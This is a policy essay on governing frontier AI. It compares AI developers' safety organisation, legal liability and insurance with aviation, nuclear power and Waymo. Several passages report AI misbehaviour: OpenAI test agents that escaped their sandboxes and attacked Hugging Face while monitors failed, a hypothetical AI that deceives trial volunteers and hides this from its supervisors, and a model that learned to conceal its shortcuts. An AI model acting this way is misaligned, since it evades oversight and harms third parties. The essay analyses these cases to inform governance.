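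Critics of this kind of merger can point to the *Challenger* disaster. NASA's safety engineers reported to managers who were under pressure to launch, and Barkett and colleagues regard this problem as common to the disasters they studied. They want safety staff to report to someone whose job does not depend on the launch date, and they want the authority to halt a release kept separate from the authority to approve one. Kroll and colleagues, whose recommendations also draw on past disasters, add that companies need senior safety roles and should reward "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what is wrong with a plan. Such people may find it hard to keep raising problems if their manager also has to deliver the next model.

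There is also a good case for integration. A model's behaviour depends largely on how its developer trains it, so a safety team that sees only the finished model is too late to change much. In August, OpenAI said it was applying its alignment methods at more stages of training, and the researchers who build the training process are best placed to do that. According to the theory that critics rely on, safety teams that work apart from everyone else are also more likely to miss information and have their warnings ignored. The merger may therefore reduce structural secrecy while increasing production pressure.

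A company could get most of both benefits by separating two kinds of safety work. Some staff would work alongside researchers to make the model behave better. Others would test it and report to the board, or at least to an executive with no responsibility for launches. Chip companies separate designers from testers in a similar way, even though both belong to one project. OpenAI's board committee could receive such reports and already has the power to act on them.

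OpenAI's record since the merger does not settle the argument. The two large pauses and the cancelled release came after the merger, so the new structure did not prevent the company from stopping. But a string of serious incidents had made caution easier to defend that summer. The structure will matter more in a quieter period, when a safety team has an inconclusive result and no recent accident to cite.

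### The people who left

Several of OpenAI's safety leaders have said that the company put products ahead of their work. Jan Leike, who co-led a team on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 after disagreeing with the company's leaders about its priorities "for quite some time", as Fortune (2024) reported. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

In autumn 2026, OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged mishandling of sensitive information, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). The company may have had good grounds, since details of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But the dismissals may make colleagues more reluctant to discuss their worries with anyone outside. California's SB 53 forbids large developers from punishing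 safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and requires an anonymous internal channel for such concerns. It does not cover every disclosure to a journalist or a friend in the field.

David Robinson resigned in early October after three and a half years at OpenAI, where he says he led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied its major launches. Bot Mutiny reports no known link between his departure and the dismissals. In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson called the company's culture "broken". He described his former colleagues as intelligent people who try to make good choices, and blamed the way the company "sprints from one launch to the next". This resembles Vaughan's account of NASA, where capable people made a disastrous decision without bad intent.

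Robinson mainly criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the practice of releasing models in steps and fixing problems as they appear. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. According to Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, he would prefer the methods of nuclear power plants, which he summarised as "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". These methods aim to prevent any single human mistake from causing a disaster.

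OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage (Newsradio 600 KOGO, *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken*, 2026). The pauses support the claim that OpenAI will slow down when it sees a danger, but the escapes suggest that it has sometimes seen the danger too late, which was Robinson's complaint.

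Nuclear plants are a mixed example, since Perrow developed his pessimistic theory from an accident at one, and redundancy can add complexity. Their arrangements for stopping a reactor are easier to recommend. At an American plant, the licensed operators on duty can shut down the reactor without asking executives, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site. An AI company could copy both arrangements fairly quickly.

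AI companies would find it harder to copy the limits that reactor operators act on. Engineers have worked out which temperatures and pressures are safe, so an operator can shut down a reactor outside that range without having to persuade anyone first. AI safety staff rarely have such a limit. Anthropic and METR could not agree whether a model had crossed one of Anthropic's own thresholds, and OpenAI could say only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Thiokol's engineers were in a similar position in 1986. They had good reason to fear the cold but too little data to prove that the seals would fail, and their managers treated the lack of proof as permission to launch.

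## Does liability make AI developers careful?

Liability, a company's legal duty to pay for harm, may make its managers more reluctant to overrule the safety staff. It matters most to people who are not the company's customers, such as a patient whose hospital loses its records after someone else's AI agent breaks in.

### How the incentive works

Suppose a fault in a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 million of harm, so the expected harm is $1 million. Extra testing would cost $300,000 and halve the chance. A company that has to pay for the harm would do the testing, because it cuts the company's expected liability by $500,000. It would not spend $600,000 on the same improvement, and society would not benefit if it did, because the spending would exceed the expected harm prevented. More generally, a company that spends x on care has a chance p(x) of causing harm L, and it does best by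 choosing the x that minimises x + p(x)L. Economists call that level of spending efficient.

Under negligence, unlike strict liability, a company can avoid paying damages by taking the care a court would expect. If courts set that standard at the efficient level, both rules lead companies to spend the same amount on precautions.

In a negligence case, the court has to decide what a careful developer would have done, which is hard when experts disagree about how to test a model. It doesn't have to accept the industry's usual practice as careful enough. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 US case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but the owner still lost, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. An AI company could likewise lose even if its rivals test no better.

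Legal scholars disagree about which liability rule suits AI. Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues for strict liability. He thinks negligence only makes companies adopt well-established precautions, whereas a company that pays for every harm has a reason to invent better ones. Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence, because many of AI's benefits go to people who never pay the developer. For example, a model that finds software flaws may help some criminals and many more defenders. Under strict liability, its developer would pay for the harm those criminals caused, with no reduction for the harm the model helped defenders prevent.

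Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about harm that nobody could have predicted. Weil argues that negligence law can't deal with it, because a court couldn't identify a precaution the company should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that a court can find the release itself careless, just as a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He found no AI developer that had defended itself in court by calling its model's behaviour unpredictable. Each claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. His answer is convincing for a chatbot that encourages suicide, which juries will readily condemn. It is less certain how a court would treat a release that most experts considered sensible at the time.

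Neither rule has much effect unless someone can trace the harm to the developer, the victim can sue, and the company can pay. A family whose son followed a chatbot's fatal advice may find the conversation on his phone, but the victims of a biological weapon may never learn which model, if any, helped its maker. Business customers often sign away much of their right to sue. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

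### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $1 billion. A $200 million precaution that halves this chance would avoid $500 million of expected harm, so it is well worth taking. But if the company has only $50 billion to lose, its expected liability is $50 million, and the precaution would reduce that by $25 million. A company that considers only its own money will not spend $200 million to save $25 million, even if every court works perfectly.

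A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay in full for the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such a company takes too little care under strict liability, and none at all if its assets are small enough. The company may also enter a dangerous business that it should have left alone. Shavell's example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

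A negligence rule reduces the problem somewhat. If a court would accept the $200 million precaution as reasonable care, taking it removes the company's expected liability entirely, whereas under strict liability it only halves it.

| Most the company can lose | Saved by the precaution under strict liability | Saved by the precaution under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $25 million | $50 million |
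| $200 billion | $100 million | $200 million |
| $400 billion | $200 million | $400 million |
| $1 trillion | $500 million | $1 billion |

Under negligence, the precaution pays for itself once the company has $200 billion to lose, but under strict liability the company must have $400 billion to lose. A company with $50 billion does not take the precaution under either rule.

Ramakrishnan relies on this advantage of negligence, but one of his own examples shows its limits. A developer with $5 billion in assets has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. It can spend $10 million on basic safety, which cuts the chance to 1%, $50 million on advanced safety, which cuts it to 0.5%, or $200 million on comprehensive safety, which cuts it to 0.1%. Comprehensive safety is best for society. Under strict liability, the company does best with basic safety, at a total expected cost of $60 million.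 If courts treat advanced safety as reasonable care under negligence, the company does better by choosing it, because it spends $50 million and owes nothing. But if courts require comprehensive safety, the company would have to spend $200 million to avoid an expected cost of $60 million, so it chooses basic safety. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt either advanced or comprehensive safety, but on these figures the incentive is never strong enough for comprehensive safety.

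Executives don't decide by such calculations alone. Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its managers that good testing might protect the company in court. Lawyers can't make that argument under strict liability, and he fears that people who are less sensitive to risk would then make more of the decisions.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether AI developers could survive a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Using figures from mid-2025, he concluded that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, and that many start-ups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might survive if investors gave them more money, but a disaster could frighten investors away. Both companies have grown enormously since. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks the race for market share distorts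 the industry more than developers' inability to pay does, which surprised him. But that conclusion depends on the size of the liability he tested, and a trillion-dollar harm would be fifty times as large.

### Airlines, reactors and chips

Air crashes come close to meeting all the conditions for liability to work. Investigators usually find the cause, victims' families can hire specialist lawyers, and airlines and manufacturers are large and insured. Under the Montreal Convention, which covers most international flights, an airline must compensate a dead passenger's family for proven losses up to about $200,000, even if it did nothing wrong. Above that, it must pay unless it proves that it was not negligent or that someone else was entirely to blame. Families can also sue the manufacturer over a faulty design.

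The prospect of paying for a danger can influence a company only if the company recognises the danger. The threat of legal and commercial losses did not stop Boeing from letting a single sensor activate the 737 MAX's flight-control software. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA, including about $1.8 billion for its airline customers and $500 million for the families of the crash victims. Boeing had already estimated that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion, so the settlement, which was separate from the families' own lawsuits, was small beside the commercial loss.

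Small aircraft provide rare statistical evidence on the effects of liability. In 1994, after manufacturers complained that lawsuits were ruining them, Congress barred most claims against them over small planes more than 18 years old. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok later found that accidents became less likely once a plane's manufacturer was no longer liable, apparently because owners and pilots changed how they flew. This shows that making one party pay can make another less careful. An AI developer's customers might likewise supervise an agent less closely if they knew the developer would pay for its mistakes. But because the result concerns old planes, whose design could no longer be changed, it does not show that manufacturers would design new ones as carefully without liability.

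Nuclear power is the closest precedent for harm too large to pay for. Private insurers would not fully cover America's first commercial reactors, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Today each plant buys about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the other reactors must contribute too, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The industry's total liability is capped at about $16 billion. Because every operator may have to pay for an accident at another plant, each has a financial reason to care how the others behave. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap does not limit the harm an accident can do.

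Japan made its nuclear operators strictly liable without any cap, yet Tokyo Electric Power neglected its Fukushima plant's defences against a large tsunami. When the plant melted down in 2011, the company could not pay for the damage, and the government had to rescue it and take control of it. The case is an example of Shavell's problem on a national scale. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts in Japan's nuclear governance before the accident.

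Lawsuits play only a small part in making chip designers careful. A faulty chip usually wastes its owner's money or time rather than causing injury, and US courts mostly leave such losses to the contract between buyer and seller. No court ordered Intel's $475 million Pentium recall, and a federal judge later dismissed a class action by owners of Intel processors over the Meltdown and Spectre flaws. Since chip companies check their designs mainly to avoid having to revise and remanufacture them, their record is weak evidence of whether courts could make AI developers careful.

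### Charging companies for near misses

Weil accepts that courts cannot make developers pay damages after the worst catastrophes, so he wants courts to make them pay for the risk earlier. If a model does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of that greater harm.

He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, $10 million in total. A court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. The court therefore awards each participant another $20 million.

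US law does not currently work this way. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has suggested that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. In Weil's example they are 200 times the compensation. He believes state courts or legislatures could change the rules, and he wants legislatures to act early, because liability can influence developers only if they know about it in advance.

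The risk is also hard to estimate. In the example, a jury that put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02% would award $200 million instead of $2 billion, and no expert could show which figure was right. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and before they have seen the system fail. That is a fair answer, but a jury has to set a sum, while a regulator can require a sensible precaution without putting a precise number on the danger.

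The example also assumes that the near miss happens. Suppose only one in ten deployments this dangerous leads to a lawsuit before it leads to catastrophe. A developer then expects to pay $200 million instead of $2 billion. To restore the full incentive, the court would have to award $20 billion, which could bankrupt some of the developers the award was meant to influence.

In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil conceded that companies might work hard to remove the small failures that lead to lawsuits but do little about the catastrophic risk. He would therefore base damages on how closely the small failures are connected to the catastrophic risk. The worry is serious because a developer can make a model's visible misbehaviour disappear without removing its cause. Google did this by accident when its penalty for taking shortcuts taught a model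 to stop mentioning them.

### The lawsuits so far

Most of the injury claims against AI companies concern chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother in Florida sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to a chatbot. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead, including claims that the app was a defective product. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which had licensed Character Technologies' technology, agreed to settle this case and several similar ones, so no jury decided the case.

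In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. They also claim that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google announcement, and that Sam Altman overruled staff who asked for more time. OpenAI denies responsibility and says it tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health. If the case reaches trial, a jury may have to decide whether the release schedule was reasonable, which is otherwise up to the company's managers.

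Both companies changed their products. Character Technologies barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in late 2025, and OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raine family sued. Journalists, senators and regulators were also pressing the companies, so we can't attribute the changes to the lawsuits alone. But the changes addressed the harm the families had sued over, and the suits had supplied much of the evidence these other groups were using. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the reputational damage from a lawsuit often deters a company more than the financial cost.

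More claims have followed. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 new complaints against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October, and a California court is handling many of the earlier ones together. Some of the claims do not involve suicide. In one case, reported in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents say that the chatbot drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept their daughter alive.

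Eight of the October complaints came from state attorneys general, who had reached a settlement with Meta in August over its treatment of teenagers. They accuse OpenAI of describing its products as safe when they were not, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. They also cite the attack on Hugging Face, and Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. That claim deserves the most attention because it concerns what a developer does before it sells anything. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, so courts in nine states will consider similar arguments.

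Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books is probably the largest sum an AI developer has agreed to pay. Copyright law works well for claimants because they can show which works a company copied and the law sets damages for each one. People harmed by a model's behaviour have a harder task, and may struggle even to find an expert witness because, as Ramakrishnan observes, many of the people who understand these models have worked for the developers or depend on them for access.

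### New laws and proposals

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will make it easier to sue AI developers. It expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. It imposes strict liability for defects, so a victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the victim has shown that this is likely.

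The directive compensates only individuals, for death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data, so a company can't claim under it if an AI agent attacks its servers. In most countries, a developer can also avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence might succeed when an AI behaves in the unpredicted ways that worry Weil.

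A separate AI Liability Directive would have helped people sue for negligence, partly by letting courts presume a link between a developer's fault and what its system did. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

American legislators have mostly favoured disclosure requirements over liability. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that California's governor vetoed a bill that dealt with liability for harm, then signed SB 53, which does not focus on it. The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If the developer could pay, this would help anyone in Hugging Face's position, who at present might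 have to persuade a court to recognise a new legal duty.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers could volunteer for certification by private bodies that the government oversees. In return, nobody could sue them under tort law when customers misuse their models. This might persuade companies to accept outside checks that they now avoid. But misuse mostly harms third parties, who would lose the right to seek compensation from the developer, even though certification cannot yet show that a powerful model is safe.

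In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models, Claims Journal reported. The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity. A court order to stop would avoid the problem of payment because it takes effect before the harm. But it is a lot to ask a judge to use a law about business practices to halt this work across the industry over a disaster that has not happened.

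### Will insurers do the policing?

An insurer that has to pay for accidents wants fewer of them, so it may inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. Fire insurers wrote many of the safety codes that American builders now follow. Weil would therefore require developers to buy insurance in proportion to how dangerous their models could be. A developer that could not find an affordable policy would have to persuade investors to put up the money instead, or keep the model off the market.

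Developers are unlikely to buy enough insurance voluntarily. A fair premium for a 0.1% chance of a trillion-dollar loss is $1 billion, but an uninsured company with $50 billion to lose has an expected loss of only $50 million. As Shavell showed, most of the premium would cover damages that the company would never have had to pay.

A legal requirement could overcome that reluctance, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that compulsory cover tends to make companies safer when insurers can see how much care they take, and less safe when insurers can't. METR's staff found it hard to judge Anthropic's safeguards even with special access, so an ordinary insurer would probably struggle.

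The insurance market is also too small. Suppose the law required the company with $50 billion to buy another $20 billion of cover, about the most available commercially. If the insurer noticed the $200 million precaution and lowered the premium accordingly, taking the precaution would save the company $35 million instead of $25 million.

Insurers are moving away from covering AI. CSIS reports that more than 60 American insurers asked in 2026 to exclude AI from future policies, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of those requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed refusing any claim that involved "any actual or alleged use" of AI. An industry study compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight common types of business insurance and found that 90 of the 112 combinations were excluded. Companies could still insure against a few risks, including injury and property damage caused by faulty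 AI.

Insurers struggle to cover AI mainly because they can't see how their customers use it and fear that one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. Car insurance works because crashes are mostly independent of one another, but an AI developer's customers may all be running the same faulty model.

OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, which is tiny compared with its quarterly losses. It and Anthropic have both considered setting up their own insurance companies. Such a company can set money aside, but it doesn't provide the outside assessment of risk that might make a developer more careful. Some specialist insurers offer AI policies, usually for no more than $25 million to $50 million. Munich Re, for example, insures a mortgage-screening tool whose performance it has evaluated. Insurance is supposed to improve safety through such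 evaluations, but a tool with one job is far easier to evaluate than a general-purpose model.

Trout thinks insurers could still improve safety if governments designed the market carefully. He wants a law that requires the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialist insurer that they own together, and forbids them from insuring themselves. A shared insurer could afford experts and would see every company's mistakes. Each developer would also pay for the others' accidents, which is the most useful feature of the American nuclear system. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising more money through catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn regular payments but lose their capital if a defined disaster occurs. Both ideas could increase the money available to victims, but neither could raise a trillion dollars.

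### Why liability can discourage testing

In a lawsuit, the records a mature company keeps can become evidence that it knew of a danger, and that knowledge can expose it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks liability gives developers a reason not to investigate dangers. The October complaints used OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack, and the November suit used executives' warnings. A cautious lawyer at another company might well conclude that publishing less is safer.

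Regulators in other dangerous industries require companies to test, whether or not liability encourages it. AI developers do most of their testing voluntarily, so society has more to lose if they stop.

Ramakrishnan suggests several ways to change the incentive. A company could pay extra damages if it had failed to look for a harm or report it, or had not hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable if the company had gone without such evaluators or skipped a precaution that a comparable rival was using. Personal liability partly addresses the judgment-proof problem, because directors could lose their own homes even when the company is too small to pay. US law protects honest investigation of aviation accidents more directly, by keeping the NTSB's conclusions out of damages suits.

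Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these changes would be enough. In 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation of AI might be premature and that the ordinary law of damages was a better basis for governing it. He now says that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging and that developers urgently need independent supervision before harm occurs. He also warns that liability could make a company more reckless after a disaster. A company that expects a ruinous judgment has little more to lose, so it may rush out a product in the hope of earning enough to survive.

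### Harms that nobody can sue over

Liability already gives AI companies a reason to protect identifiable users from common and obvious harms. For most other harms to people outside the company, the incentive is weak or untested. Negligence law mainly protects people against physical injury and damage to property, but when an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, the loss may be purely financial. Computer-crime law may not fit either, because it was written for people who intend to break in. Ramakrishnan wants courts to hold developers responsible when a model does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, but courts have not yet generally accepted such a duty.

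Some harms have no suitable claimant. Weil gives the example of political disinformation, which may damage an election without injuring any one voter enough to support a claim. He also imagines that Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, and that OpenAI, trying to stay ahead, rushes out a model that hurts someone. The victim might be able to sue OpenAI, but no court would hold Meta responsible for increasing the pressure.

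Liability is also a poor way to pay for safety research. A company that discovered how to make models reliably honest would help all its rivals and their customers, but it would save only its own share of the damages. Weil is among the most optimistic about liability, yet in a post for the Institute for Law & AI he treats this research as a public good that damages cannot fund. He proposes that governments pay for it through grants and prizes.

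## Can AI companies learn from accidents in time?

Tests, safety staff and lawsuits won't remove every fault, and AI companies will discover the rest through accidents, as aircraft makers did. Learning from accidents takes time. A passenger's risk of dying on a flight roughly halved every decade, which was fast enough because air travel also grew over decades and no single accident killed more than several hundred people.

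### The argument that there is time

The best-known argument that AI companies will have enough time to learn from accidents comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They separate three steps that people often treat as one: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and other people change how they work to use those products. The first step can happen very quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the other two to take decades. They also think AI's risks, like its benefits, come mainly from use.

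Their historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their factories around production lines, nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station opened.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people adopt AI especially slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. They had earlier listed about 50 systems that predict how individuals will behave, such as who will commit a crime, and most still used simple, decades-old statistical methods. More complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. The medical-records company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly flagging cases that doctors had already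 noticed.

The same limit slowed self-driving cars. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Cars also improve with practice, but they took over two decades because developers could not safely expand each round of practice very far beyond the last. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that rules can keep up. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden stock market fall that automated trading probably contributed to, regulators introduced curbs such as automatic pauses in trading.

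In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor defended the thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They described the thesis as an account of how technology and society affect each other that does not depend on any particular forecast, but they still rejected the idea of a "fast takeoff", a sudden leap in AI's abilities. Both essays predate this year's incidents.

In 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits driverless taxis well, because these are still spreading city by city under a regulator's supervision. It fits general-purpose models badly, because developers release new ones much faster than that. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that release is not the same as adoption, since customers need time to change their habits. But a company that has already given an agent access to its computers has been through that slow change, and it can receive a more capable agent without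 changing anything else.

AI developers also adopt AI much faster than hospitals do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's own work moved, within about three years, from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that wrote entire files. Slow adoption by the public also gave Hugging Face no protection in July, because OpenAI had never released the model that did most of the damage.

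### Waymo's safety organisation

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is the best example of an AI company that has built a safety organisation along traditional lines. It expanded slowly. It began testing on public roads in 2009, and by 2020 its cars had driven over 20 million miles, mostly with a trained operator ready to take over (*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, 2020). They reached a million miles without a human driver in early 2023, with two collisions of the kind people report to the police (Waymo, 2023). By that December the driverless total was over 7 million, and by June 2026 it was 271 million.

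*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether a new version of its driving software is ready. For one, engineers test the software in simulated conflicts that other road users cause, such as a car pulling out in front of it. They compare the result with a model of how a sober driver watching the danger would have reacted. For another, they predict the collision rate per million miles from real collisions and from simulations of how near misses might have ended, then compare it with the rate for human drivers. Other criteria cover hacking, traffic rules, and stopping where the car would block others.

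Waymo's reviewers consider the criteria together instead of combining the results into a single number. Favarò and colleagues, who all work at Waymo, say this is because nobody can yet add up every source of risk in so complex a system. They do not publish the pass marks. After a release, the company checks its predictions against actual crashes.

Waymo also has a safety case, which documents this process and examines whether it justifies confidence in the cars. In 2025 the testing company TÜV SÜD audited how Waymo manages the safety case, reading its policies and interviewing staff, and confirmed that its management met an international standard (Waymo, 2025). As in much of aviation's software certification, the auditors checked the company's method, not how safe the cars were.

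In California, a company must test its self-driving cars with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service, under rules announced in the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It must complete 50,000 miles in each phase and prepare a safety case. The department can limit where a fleet drives, how fast, in what weather and with how many cars.

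Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles on city streets, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 841 crashes avoided. Crashes that caused serious injury or death were 95% less common.

The company did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and it publishes a list of them so that others can repeat the work. The most debatable step is a correction for the 32% of injury crashes that people are thought not to report, which raises the human crash rate by nearly half. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, which means many of those miles were driven by a product that no longer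 exists.

### The freeway ban

The comparison also leaves out freeways. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another tried to get around police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November the DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from the state's freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips nationwide.

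Waymo filed two recalls a week later. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that each appeared to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, which Waymo's cars had entered in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Nobody was hurt, but the company had no remedy yet except to keep the cars off freeways. The other followed a collision and concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Waymo had finished the software update for that fault before filing the recall.

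Both faults came to light quickly, and a regulator stopped the dangerous part of the service within days. Repairing a fault was harder. Waymo had already paused freeway trips in May after similar incidents, made changes, and gradually resumed from late July, but its cars then entered construction zones again. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* covers an earlier recall for much the same problem. A software update from late 2025 was meant to stop the cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after the update, and federal investigators want to know whether it failed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

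Favourable conditions made it possible for Waymo to learn from experience. Its cars have one task in a limited set of cities, and police records show how often people crash on the same roads. Injury crashes are also common enough to compare the cars with human drivers. At the human rate, 10 million miles would produce about 38 of them, so a fleet that had only seven would clearly be doing better. The DMV could also restrict the cars without first proving in court that they had injured anyone.

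A frontier AI developer has almost none of Waymo's advantages. Its model does thousands of different tasks, many of which have no human record to compare it with. When the model contributes to an accident, the victim may not know that it was involved, and the developer may not know either. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism is more plausible for some narrow uses, such as a model that only reads medical scans in hospitals that track the outcomes, because these come closer to Waymo's position. Waymo still needed more than one attempt to keep its cars out of roadworks, so the developer of a general-purpose model should not assume that its first repair has worked.

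### How OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes, broke into some of the company's own research systems and attacked Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI connected itself to the attack, and on 26 August it published a 37-page technical report. The report came quickly compared with a full inquiry into an air crash, which often takes a year or more. In that time, an AI developer may replace its leading model several times.

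OpenAI also admitted to failures in how it monitored the tests and responded to warnings. It acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet in late May. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how much the agents had been communicating with each other. OpenAI's monitors for written reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

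As at NASA and Three Mile Island, someone in the organisation had the warning, but the people with the power to act either did not receive it or did not think it serious enough.

OpenAI also brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, whose 91-page analysis came out on the same day. They received about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and spoke to staff. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), they found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, when people had believed it was one or two.

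But OpenAI chose what the independent firms would examine. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. That period includes most of the attack on Hugging Face, but not the warnings in May and June or the week in which OpenAI failed to notice what had happened. The firms therefore studied how the agents behaved, while OpenAI investigated its own management with advisers it had selected. In an air accident inquiry, independent investigators would decide how far back to look. Investigators with that power could have asked why the on-call staff let the test continue, and whether anyone had told them to keep it on schedule.

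Forlini also notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents, so other developers cannot judge whether the wording contributed. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law requiring companies to publish both the instructions and the agents' actions.

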